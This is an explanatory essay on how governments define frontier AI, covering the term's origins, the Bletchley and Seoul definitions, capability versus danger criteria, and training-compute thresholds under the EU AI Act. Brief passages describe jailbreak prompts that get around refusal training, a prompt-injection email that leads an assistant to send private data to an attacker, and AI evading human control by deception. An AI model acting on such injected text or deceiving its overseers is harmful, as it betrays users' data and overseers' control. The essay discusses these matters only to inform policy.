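# Frontier AI: how governments define the most capable general-purpose models, and the case for assessing their risks together

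## What "frontier AI" refers to and where the term came from

Frontier AI is the policy term for the most capable current general-purpose AI models, the kind that power chatbots and software agents such as ChatGPT and Claude. Officials, companies and researchers use it mainly when discussing risks, such as a model helping someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen, or operators losing control of a model. The term entered diplomacy in 2023, when the United Kingdom convened a summit on frontier AI at Bletchley Park. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) observes that the term still has no single agreed definition. Most definitions depend on what the best models can do at the time, so a model that qualifies this year may no longer qualify by the end of next year.

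### The models and how developers train them

A general-purpose model can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as drafting a contract, finding a bug in a program and explaining a tax form. Narrow AI does one task or a small set of them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What is a foundation model?* (2023) gives the example of a bank's model for predicting which loan applicants will default, which could not also serve as a chatbot. Narrow AI can still be powerful, as AlphaFold is at predicting the structures of proteins.

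Frontier models get their breadth from training. Most are large language models, and the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 summit, describes how developers make them in two phases. During pre-training, the model works through millions or billions of documents, predicting word by word what comes next. Its predictions are random at first, and the training procedure reduces the errors by adjusting the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The usual explanation for why this simple exercise produces such broad abilities is that predicting text of every kind takes some grasp of grammar, facts, arithmetic and computer code. During fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller, carefully chosen set of material so that it handles particular tasks well and behaves as they and their users want. Since 2023, developers have also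 relied more on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a good result.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists legal thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations. According to the UK discussion paper, training compute grew by a factor of 55 million over the previous decade. Ian Hogarth, who then chaired the British government's AI taskforce, gave the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee a figure of 100 million, in evidence that appears in its *Large language models* (2023). Companies pay for this growth because of what researchers call scaling laws, which let developers forecast how fast a model's errors in predicting the next word will fall as compute and data increase.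 Developers are much less able to predict which particular skills will appear.

Compute measures what goes into a model, and the amount needed to reach a given level of ability keeps changing. According to the UK paper, better algorithms roughly halved the compute needed for a given performance each year. At that rate, a result that took 10^25 operations in one year would take about an eighth as many three years later.

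An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) divide the evaluations that bear on severe harm into tests for dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and tests for a tendency to use such capabilities harmfully. Evaluators also test safeguards, for instance by trying to persuade a model to comply with a request it should refuse.

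A reassuring test result is weaker evidence than it seems, because it shows only that the model failed with the prompts and tools the evaluator used. Users often discover abilities that testing before release missed, the UK paper notes, and a better prompt, a web browser or a better "scaffold" (software that lets the model plan and act in steps) can make a model more capable without retraining. It also matters who does the testing, because a developer's own staff know the model's design and can usually examine its inner workings, while outsiders mostly see what a customer sees.

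How much outsiders see depends on how the developer releases the model. A closed model stays on servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and other people use it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. The developer can watch for misuse, add safeguards and cut off a customer. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters. Anyone can then download, run and modify them, and nobody can recall them. Fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of what pre-training costs, so people who could not have built the model can still add skills to it or remove its safeguards. Open weights also let a government with suitable hardware and staff run its own tests without anyone's permission.

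### A few companies in two countries

In December 2026, the most capable public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models come from China. The leading companies have hardly changed since June 2023, when the UK government's press release *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's DeepMind as the "three most advanced frontier AI labs".

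Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, finds that advanced model development and large-scale compute are concentrated in a small number of countries. The Next Web (2026) reports the survey's figures for the two leaders, the United States and China. American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025, and Chinese companies produced 30, twice their 2024 total. Private investment was $285.9 billion in the United States, 23 times the $12.4 billion in China, though these figures exclude Chinese state spending. The gap in performance between the two countries' models was under three percentage points.

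The gap between closed and open models is also short. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. A dangerous ability that first appears behind an American company's API may therefore appear within a few months in a model that anyone can download. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models*, which tracks this gap, features an October 2026 report in which the Chinese model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

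So a given level of capability spreads quickly, but the most capable models still come from a few developers. Hogarth told the Lords in 2023 that GPT-3 was the only model of its scale in the world when OpenAI trained it, and that three years later there were, by his estimate, more than a hundred.

This is awkward for all governments except those of the United States and China. Their citizens, banks and hospitals use models whose developers answer mainly to foreign regulators. If a model makes cyberattacks easier, the victims can be anywhere. Yet these governments may have no legal power to demand access to a closed model before release, and may lack staff who could use that access. Britain has a strong research base and DeepMind's headquarters, but the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) says in its first progress report that the responsible department had about 1,500 civil servants in June 2023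 and one frontier AI researcher, who had paused a PhD to join. Without neutral evaluators, the Taskforce warns, companies would be "marking their own homework". Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said "No one country can do this alone" when he announced the summit.

### From cutting-edge research to public danger

The phrase is older than the summit, and it used to have a more positive tone. Nerlich (2023), in *Frontier AI*, a post on a University of Nottingham blog, searched a news database and an index of academic articles for early uses. The Oxford English Dictionary's first example of "frontier" as an adjective meaning "cutting-edge" dates from 1955 and concerns guided missiles. "Frontier AI" began to appear around 2018, often in Chinese sources. In March of that year *China Daily* reported the science minister's plan to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues", and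 the first journal articles Nerlich found, from 2019, were by Chinese authors writing about medicine and finance. All of these writers meant research at the cutting edge. The search was quick, and Nerlich says more work is needed, but it found the phrase in use five years before it became a category of risk.

That second meaning developed over a few months in 2023. In May, Shevlane and colleagues, a group from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, argued that extreme risks would be concentrated at the frontier for the time being, because more capable models can do more things, including harmful ones, and researchers understand novel models less well. In a press release on 7 June, the British government promised that the summit would consider the risks of "frontier systems".

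*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published on 6 July, made the term a subject for regulators. It used "frontier AI" for highly capable models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety, and gave three reasons why ordinary regulation would struggle with them. Dangerous capabilities can emerge without the developer expecting or noticing them. A developer cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use. Models also spread beyond the developer's controls through open release, theft or imitation. The paper proposed safety standards, duties to register and report, and means of enforcement that might extend to licences.

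Later that month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, which they introduced in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023). The Forum's membership criteria included its own definition of frontier models, based on capability. Only organisations that develop and deploy such models could join, so deciding membership was one of the first practical uses of a definition of the frontier.

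Some critics concluded that the industry invented the term. Jack Stilgoe, who works on responsible innovation, wrote that OpenAI had coined it, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* dated the coinage to the July paper. The British press release in June and the Chinese reports in 2018 rule this out. The July paper was also not OpenAI's alone. Its lead author worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and four of its 24 authors listed OpenAI among their affiliations. The suspicion of industry influence is better supported. A third of the paper's authors had ties to OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or the research arm of the AI company Cohere, and OpenAI published the paper on its own website.

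### Why Britain chose it over the alternatives

By June 2023 the British government was already speaking of frontier systems, but its own expert body was still called the AI Foundation Model Taskforce. That month the government appointed Ian Hogarth to lead the body, which had £100 million in initial funding (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). On 7 September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. The minister said the new name acknowledged the body's role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023).

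*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), from Stanford, introduced the term "foundation model" for models that learn from broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The Stanford researchers had considered "general-purpose model" but rejected it because it did not convey that such a model is an unfinished base for other people to build on. That emphasis suits a regulator interested in supply chains, and Britain's competition authority kept the term. It published its review of the market for "AI Foundation Models" eleven days after the Taskforce dropped the words from its name. The term was too broad for a summit about the most dangerous systems, because many foundation models are small, old or harmless.

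"General-purpose AI" had the same drawback. It was also already a category in the European Union's draft AI Act, and Anderljung and colleagues say in a footnote that they avoided the term to prevent confusion. The British summit's definition still begins with "highly capable general-purpose AI models". Frontier AI is best understood as a subset of general-purpose AI, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) still describes it this way. General-purpose models can perform a wide range of tasks, and frontier models are those that are also among the most capable of their time.

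*What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a 2023 forum post for people who brief policymakers, compares six terms. It finds that "superintelligence" sounds like science fiction to many people, while "advanced AI" has the advantage of being neutral but doesn't specify how advanced. "Frontier" was well received in Washington, where it recalled Kennedy's New Frontier and the more recent Endless Frontier Act, though it reminded one person consulted for the post of American colonial expansion. The post also warned that people who used the term might seem sympathetic to industry because the companies had adopted it.

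The term "frontier AI" came with a choice about which risks to discuss. In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit*, an introduction for participants, officials limited the meeting mainly to misuse and loss of control, and left bias, misinformation and job losses to other international forums and domestic policy. Stilgoe called the risks on the summit's list "mostly imaginary". Others wanted governments to deal first with the inaccurate and prejudiced systems that police forces and employers were already using. This is a serious complaint about priorities, but a different term probably would not have resolved it. The officials also conceded that the boundary was imperfect, since some narrow systems can have dangerous capabilities.

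A loose term can do more damage in a statute than in a conference title, because in a statute it determines who has legal duties. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, describes how the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" above a fixed speed in the 1990s, and had to raise the limit six times within a decade as ordinary machines caught up. "Frontier" avoids this problem because its meaning changes as the technology advances, but a company needs to know on a particular day whether its model is covered. Which models count, and who decides? Why should governments assess the risks of those models jointly, when each has its own regulators and its own secrets to protect? If the case for joint assessment is sound, which models should evaluators examine, given that some of the most capable belong to companies that can refuse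 access and others are already on thousands of hard drives?

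## Most capable or most dangerous: two ways to define the frontier

The British government defined frontier AI in two different ways about two months apart. In September 2023, its announcement renaming an expert body the Frontier AI Taskforce described frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". Nerlich traces that wording to a July blog post from the Centre for the Governance of AI. By the November summit, officials had dropped danger from the definition and instead compared models with the best existing ones.

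Whether governments define the frontier by capability or by danger affects which models they examine. The most capable models are the obvious place to look for new dangers, but they are not necessarily dangerous, and less capable models can be dangerous too.

### The summit definition, phrase by phrase

The UK government's discussion paper for the summit defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models". Such a model has to handle a "wide variety of tasks", and its abilities have to "match or exceed" those "present in today's most advanced models".

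The phrase "highly capable" adds little to the definition, because any model that matches the best ones is highly capable by the standards of its day. It would matter only if the best general-purpose models were weak, as they were in 2018, and officials gave no minimum level.

The terms "general-purpose" and "wide variety of tasks" exclude narrow AI. The discussion paper names AlphaGo, which plays a board game, AlphaFold, and DALL·E 3, which draws pictures from written descriptions. It is harder to say how wide the variety must be. Anderljung and colleagues tried to define this by the training data, which they would call broad if it covered many economically or strategically useful tasks, as a large collection of web pages does but a set of weather records does not. They still found the idea too vague for a regulation, and suggested that a regulator might do better to list types of model,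 or behaviours such as answering questions competently on many topics.

Officials did not specify how to judge whether a model's capabilities "match or exceed" those of the leading models. One model may be the best at writing software and another at chemistry. Requiring a model to match the leaders at everything might exclude every model, including the leaders, while requiring only one skill would admit a mediocre model that excels at something narrow, such as Icelandic grammar. In practice, anyone who applies the definition has to combine many test results into one score, so the choice of tests helps determine which models count. The definition also refers to capabilities "present in" the leading models, which include some that no one has discovered yet, since users keep finding abilities that testing missed.

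The phrase leaves no margin for a model that is slightly worse than the best. Two other definitions from 2023 differ on this point. The Frontier Model Forum, as quoted by Nerlich, reserved the term for large-scale models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, that covers only unreleased models, because a model counts as existing once a company releases it. Shevlane and colleagues' broader definition, which Anderljung and colleagues quote in a footnote, includes models "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models", provided that they differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. This condition excludes near-copies of models that evaluators already understand, which is sensible if evaluators are short of time.

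### Narrow AI, out and in again

The summit documents disagree about narrow AI. In its introduction for participants, the UK government used the discussion paper's definition but brought some narrow systems back into the meeting's scope. Officials explained that nobody could know how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be, and that general-purpose models might use narrow ones as tools. For example, a chatbot that cannot predict a protein's shape itself may be able to run a program that does.

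*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) went further and included narrow AI in its description of the frontier. It covers general-purpose models "as well as relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". The requirement to "match or exceed" the most advanced models comes next, and the grammar leaves unclear whether it applies to narrow systems too. Applying it to them makes little sense, since AlphaFold does not match a chatbot at a wide variety of tasks. On a more natural reading, the sentence contains both definitions of the frontier, because general-purpose models qualify if they are among the most capable and narrow ones qualify if they could cause harm.

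The test for narrow AI sets no minimum level of harm. A bank's loan model that turns down creditworthy applicants causes harm, so only the undefined word "relevant" excludes it. Later in the text, the signatories place a "particularly strong responsibility" on developers of systems that are both "unusually powerful and potentially harmful". This third test is the strictest because a system must meet both conditions.

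The definition changed again at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) reports that 16 companies agreed there to a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and it adopts their definition. As quoted in *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, the definition covers highly capable general-purpose "models or systems" that match or exceed the capabilities of "the most advanced models". It again excludes narrow AI. It also adds the word "systems", which brings in the tools and planning software around a model, and drops the word "today's".

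A more recent definition, from an international body based in China, is the broadest. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) counts models at the frontier of capability "in general-purpose or specialized domains", together with the software agents and robots built on them. This definition would presumably include AlphaFold again. The writing group, which drew on Chinese and foreign experts, set no threshold for size or training compute. It also made the boundary depend on a model's tools, permissions and surroundings, so the same model might count as frontier at one company but not at another.

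### What "today's" means in 2026

The phrase "today's most advanced models" is ambiguous to a reader in 2026. "Today" could mean November 2023, which would set the standard at the models that then powered ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard, or it could mean the day someone applies the definition, in which case the standard rises as models improve.

British officials probably meant a frontier that moves as models improve. In the introduction for participants, the UK government promised work to identify where the frontier "currently is and where it may advance to in the future". The Bletchley Declaration is less clear, because countries signed it on a particular date. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, and the text doesn't specify whether "today" then meant the day of the summit or the day New Zealand joined. The wording agreed at Seoul omits the word, which favours a moving frontier but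 doesn't explicitly establish one.

The two definitions now give very different results. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one scale. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

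At that rate, the best score has risen by about 30 points since September 2024. A current model that trails the leader by 10 points is therefore still far ahead of any model that existed when the delegates met at Bletchley Park. On the fixed reading, almost every general-purpose model that companies release today is frontier AI, and the term means little more than "general-purpose AI". The fixed reading does have the advantage that companies can rely on it, because a model that qualifies once will always qualify.

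If the frontier moves as more capable models are released, a strict evaluator would include only models that score 174 or more. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra would presumably count, since Epoch AI found it roughly level with Fable 5.2 in mid-November. GPT-6 Astra would have left the frontier on 9 November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, even though GPT-6 Astra itself had not changed.

That is too strict to be useful, so suppose governments allow a tolerance of 5 points. The cut-off is then 169, which is exactly GPT-6 Astra's score. If the best score keeps rising by 14 points a year, a model that sets a record stays within the tolerance for a little over four months.

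The tolerance also determines which open-weight models count as frontier AI. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. At 14 points a year, those gaps are about 3.5 and 7 points, so Kimi K3.1 Pro would fall within the tolerance and Ergo would not.

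This conversion is only an illustration, because the lags and the points come from different sets of tests. Raschka used benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, a testing company whose tests differ from Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's own comparisons also give larger gaps. At 14 points a year, a four-month lag would equal less than 5 points, but the four-month average lag that Epoch AI has measured since January 2026 went with an average gap of 8 points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A three-month lag would equal 3.5 points, but Epoch AI earlier calculated a gap of about 7 points for a lag of that length. The measured gaps may be larger partly because the record has lately risen faster than its longer trend, as Epoch AI observed when Fable 5.2 came out.

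| Model | Lag behind the best closed models | Gap at 14 points a year | Gap at 8 points per four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 3 months | 3.5 points | 6 points |
| Ergo | about 6 months | 7 points | 12 points |

With the second conversion, a tolerance of 5 points excludes both models. The lag also depends on the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Private tests are probably the fairer measure, since developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen. A government could therefore change whether a model counts as frontier by changing the tolerance, the benchmarks or the method of averaging, none of which has much to do with whether the model could hurt anyone.

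### Defining the frontier by danger

In a July 2023 paper, Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" sufficient to put public safety at severe risk. They used "severe" to mean serious physical harm or the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale, whether through misuse or accident. Their examples of dangerous capabilities were enabling a non-expert to make a biological or chemical weapon, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, hacking with unprecedented skill, and evading human control by deception.

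They illustrated how a regulator might grade such models. A chatbot that answers elementary-school questions about biology poses no severe risk. A general assistant that can digest a large scientific literature but not produce new insights falls into an uncertain middle category. An assistant that can help design vaccines and predict which variants of a pathogen would escape vaccine immunity has both safe and severely dangerous uses. The top category is for an assistant that could design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic on the scale of COVID and order its manufacture on its own.

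The word "could" extends the definition to models that have not been shown to have dangerous capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that no model in use in July 2023 appeared to have capabilities this dangerous, so a definition limited to models that do have them would have covered nothing. It would also have been useless for precautions that a developer has to take before training or release. They therefore proposed that regulators assume the next generation of leading models could qualify, and suggested looking for models that advance the state of the art as one way to find them.

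Anderljung and colleagues treated being among the most capable as a sign that a model might be dangerous. They expected the two groups to differ later, because researchers who had seen some dangerous models would be able to recognise training runs likely to produce similar abilities, even well behind the leaders. The summit definition kept the comparison with the leaders but dropped danger, which had been the reason for the comparison.

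The definition based on danger excludes dangerous narrow models. Anderljung and colleagues knew of a case in which researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it identified over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. But someone who builds a model to find poisons intends the result, or at least foresees it, so ordinary law can assign blame fairly easily. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to cover models that might be dangerous without their developers knowing. Their definition still includes a foundation model that someone could adapt to one dangerous speciality.

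### Why they expected surprises

A model's average error on its training task falls smoothly as compute grows, but particular skills can appear abruptly. Anderljung and colleagues cite language models that rather suddenly became able to unscramble words, answer questions in Farsi and do modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

Critics have called these jumps a mirage. Many tests give no credit for an almost correct answer, so a model that improves steadily scores nothing until its answers are exactly right. Anderljung and colleagues reply that the all-or-nothing result is often what matters, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. A measure that gives partial credit would also help with forecasting only if researchers knew in advance which one to use. In arithmetic, for example, a wrong answer could count as "less wrong" because the number is closer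 to the truth, or because the model made just one mistake, such as multiplying where it should have divided.

Laboratory experiments provide some evidence that sudden gains can be real. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* describes an effect called grokking, in which a small model first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, abruptly learns the rule behind them. These models have only one or two layers and about 100,000 parameters, and each exercise they are trained on has one computable answer. The experiments show that a sharp change inside a model is possible, but they are weak evidence about how often this happens in commercial models.

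Besides jumps, the argument rests on the limits of testing. Nobody can test every task a general-purpose model might perform, and faults can stay hidden for a long time. Years after OpenAI first deployed GPT-3, a user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction in a way nobody had documented.

A dangerous ability can be hard to contain even when developers know about it. They train models to refuse harmful requests, and users find prompts that get around the training. The attacker may not even be the user. Anderljung and colleagues describe an innocent-looking email that contains instructions for the recipient's AI assistant, which then sends private data to the attacker. Refusal also has a more basic limit. Marketing copy and propaganda take much the same skill to write, and the same output can be useful or harmful depending on information the model doesn't have.

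Dangerous abilities also spread, mainly because using a model costs so much less than making one. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create. Meta announced its LLaMa model that February and offered the weights only to approved researchers, but other people posted them online within a week. In March, a Stanford team trying to recreate ChatGPT spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMa on sample answers from an OpenAI model. The team later took its model offline over cost and safety concerns, but the instructions for replicating it stayed public. Thieves can also take a model before its developer releases it.

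Anderljung and colleagues warn that their examples are not necessarily typical, and that some were harmless or beneficial. But they seem to have underestimated how quickly other developers catch up. They wrote that others commonly reproduced or improved on a new result within one to two years. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight models now do so in about four months.

Each of these problems makes the others worse. A developer who does not know what a model can do has no particular reason to keep the weights private, and cannot design safeguards against an ability nobody has noticed. If someone discovers the ability after the weights are public, the developer can no longer withdraw them.

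### Where the two definitions disagree

Anderljung and colleagues described the leading models of mid-2023 as capable but not severely dangerous. These models were frontier AI under the summit definition, and the discussion paper named them as examples, but the danger definition was mostly concerned with the models that came next.

Conversely, a model can trail the leaders and still be dangerous. GLM 5.3, the Chinese open-weight model that built attacks on Firefox in Epoch AI's October 2026 report, trails the closed models it competes with. Whether those attacks amount to a severe risk to public safety is debatable, since they worked only until users received the fixes. But they are a mild version of the hacking ability on the July 2023 list, and a definition based strictly on comparison with the best models would have excluded GLM 5.3.

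The definitions also differ on when a model stops counting as frontier. If the summit definition is read as a moving one, a model drops out when competitors release better ones. Anderljung and colleagues would remove it when society's defences improve or researchers understand the risk better. They suggested monitoring uncertain cases for perhaps 12 months, after which a regulator could clear the model if no evidence of severe risk had appeared. Their approach is more sensible, because a model that can break into hospital networks becomes safer when the hospitals repair their software, not when a rival releases a model that does it faster.

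However, the danger definition could cover many more models over time, whereas the group at the top of a capability ranking stays small no matter how fast the field moves. As better algorithms let more developers reach a fixed level of danger with less compute, more models exceed that level, and evaluators might eventually have to assess hundreds of them.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for concentrating on the leading systems anyway, because society is likely to be least prepared for whatever is newest. Few firms build these systems, so a government can keep track of them without hiring many more staff, and other companies tend to copy the leading firms' practices. On this view, by the time a weaker model acquires a dangerous ability, the world has already had some months to prepare for it.

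This is a good argument for examining the leading models first, but a weaker reason to ignore the rest, because it depends on defenders using the time. In the Firefox case, the fixes existed but had not yet reached users. A slightly weaker model may also be more urgent to test than the leading one if it has open weights and the leading model is closed.

### Objections to the term

Some critics would drop the word "frontier" altogether. Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, argues in the journal *AI and Ethics* for rejecting "so-called 'frontier AI'". Sanders and Schneier (2024), in *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, object to the metaphor. They argue that the idea of open land waiting for settlers gave people in American history a "permission structure for imperialism and exploitation", and that the same could happen with AI. A company that calls its product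 the frontier invites people to think of settlement and gold rushes, where rules come later.

It is not clear that the frontier metaphor has made governments more permissive, though it flatters the companies it describes. Nerlich compares the term to the duck-rabbit drawing because it can suggest either pioneering innovation or existential risk. The officials and researchers who made it a policy term in 2023 used it to argue for more scrutiny. The term has also spread well beyond the United States, and the World Internet Conference uses it without visible American overtones. Some critics say it draws attention away from present harms. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, replies that frontier laws should focus on exceptional risks and leave discrimination and surveillance to other laws.

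The early uses of the term show that the complaint that developers coined it is wrong, but their influence is still a concern. Anderljung and colleagues list regulatory capture among the dangers of their own proposal, because regulators depend on expertise held largely by the companies. They also concede that licences could concentrate power in the firms that hold them. A definition based on capability gives those firms a further advantage, because officials judge everyone else's products against theirs.

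Vagueness is a more practical problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) invited comments, and its use of "frontier AI", "foundation models" and "artificial general intelligence" together confused some readers, although others liked the distinctions. Careful definitions of the related terms, such as Schuett's, clear up that confusion but don't specify where the frontier begins.

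Anderljung and colleagues admit that their definition is not precise enough for a regulation. They cite a list of requirements for a legal definition, which should cover neither too much nor too little and be precise, understandable, easy to apply and able to keep up with the technology. The moving version of the summit definition keeps up well but is imprecise. The danger definition targets the right models but is very hard to apply.

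The danger definition is hard to apply because it is circular. A regulator has to judge how dangerous a model is likely to be before deciding whether the rules on assessing danger apply to it. The summit definition is circular too, but only in the trivial sense that the most advanced models match themselves. Because the danger definition is circular, some of the July paper's 24 authors preferred a rule based on whether a developer is trying to create new and broad capabilities, which would not require anyone to assess danger first.

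The paper's appendix describes another approach, which uses both definitions. Regulators would identify the most capable models that testing had shown to be safe and apply the rules only to models that exceeded them, exempting any model expected to perform worse than a known safe one. The threshold would rise as evidence of safety accumulated. A rival's new release would not move it, and a model that trailed the leaders would still be covered if it was above the threshold.

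It is hard to know what "beyond" means before a model exists. A new model may use less compute and less data than the safe one and still be more dangerous, because its developer found a better algorithm or chose the data more cleverly. To judge that, a regulator would need details of the training method, which companies guard closely and which are hard to interpret even when available. Lawmakers have mostly avoided the problem by counting training compute, and the United States has since added a classified test of hacking ability.

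## How laws and orders decide whether a model counts

A company about to train a model needs to know which laws will apply to it. The phrase "match or exceed the most advanced models" is little help then, because nobody has tested the new model or knows what rivals will have released by the time it is ready. But the company can estimate training compute from how many chips it has reserved and for how long, so the European Union, California, New York and South Korea all start from that measure. The two American states also consider how much the company earns. Since June 2026, the United States government has instead tested how well a model can hack.

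A good legal test would let developers predict the result, cost little to apply, be hard to evade and still pick out the right models after several years of progress. A test based on training compute is predictable and costs little, but it does badly at picking out the right models as the technology advances. Testing a model's abilities generally does better at that, but the result is harder to predict and the testing costs more.

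### Counting operations

In late 2023, while European negotiators were still arguing about how to define the most capable models, Bas argued in *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI* for defining them by compute. More compute generally produces better performance, and a developer can work out the figure from its own records. An auditor can check it against the project's budget and the logs of chip use. A secret training run would be difficult because large clusters of chips need a lot of space and electricity, and only a few companies make the chips or rent them out at this scale. If a company reported very little compute for a surprisingly good model, that would be a reason to investigate.

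The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer developers two ways to make the estimate. The first counts the calculations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. So, for a typical language model:

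compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example because Meta published both numbers, though the model dates from 2024 and is no longer near the frontier. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of California's 10^26. The same model would have stayed just under the EU's threshold if Meta had trained it on 4 trillion tokens. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion to reach California's.

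In the second, hardware-based method, the developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a model uses 370,000 hours of Nvidia H100 chip time. At half the chip's top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, this comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At the same rate, a cluster of 20,000 H100s would pass the EU's threshold in about 12 days and California's in just under four months.

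The shortcut formula can mislead when a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many recent ones do. For example, a model might have a trillion parameters, use 50 billion of them for each token, and train on 15 trillion tokens. The correct calculation uses the 50 billion and gives 4.5 × 10^24 operations, which is below both the EU's threshold of 10^25 and California's of 10^26. Using the full trillion gives 9 × 10^25, which would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

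The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities. If a developer has another model write 100 practice examples and keeps the best 10, it has to count the compute used to write all 100. It can leave out safety testing and failed experiments that only taught its staff something. It can also leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to tell from the rest of the internet. In theory, a developer could avoid counting this compute by publishing its synthetic data before training on it, but its competitors could then use the data too.

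The Commission accepts estimates with a margin of error of 30 percent. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith may have used between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25, and the top of that range exceeds the EU's threshold. The margin matters only for models close to a threshold. Llama 3.1's whole range, for example, lies between the EU's threshold and California's.

### Above 10^25 in the European Union

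The EU's AI Act has two levels. The first covers general-purpose models, whose providers have duties such as documentation and a copyright policy. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Exceptions are possible in both directions. For example, a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

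The upper level is for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the EU's legal counterpart to frontier AI. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This wording is almost the same as the Bletchley summit's. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to have such capabilities, and the figure was unchanged in the version of 27 July 2026. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply even if the developer releases the weights openly.

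The Commission expects a developer to estimate a model's total compute before starting the main pre-training run, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the total will pass 10^25. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep counting the compute it uses, because the Commission treats any later work the same developer does on the model as part of its lifecycle. A model could therefore pass the threshold during fine-tuning, months after its release.

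A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model is an exception. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, it has to do so in its notification and provide evidence, such as benchmark results or forecasts of them. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. It will not accept the argument that safeguards make a capable model safe, because it considers that such a model still poses risks that someone has to manage.

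The guidelines also settle what "most advanced" means over time, which the Bletchley wording left open. The Commission compares a model with the leading models at the time of notification, rather than with a fixed level. Because the law's threshold is fixed at 10^25, the provider of a new model just above it should find it easier to win an exemption as the leading models improve. But a model that rivals overtake later does not leave the category automatically, and Article 52 provides for later reassessment only if the Commission designated the model.

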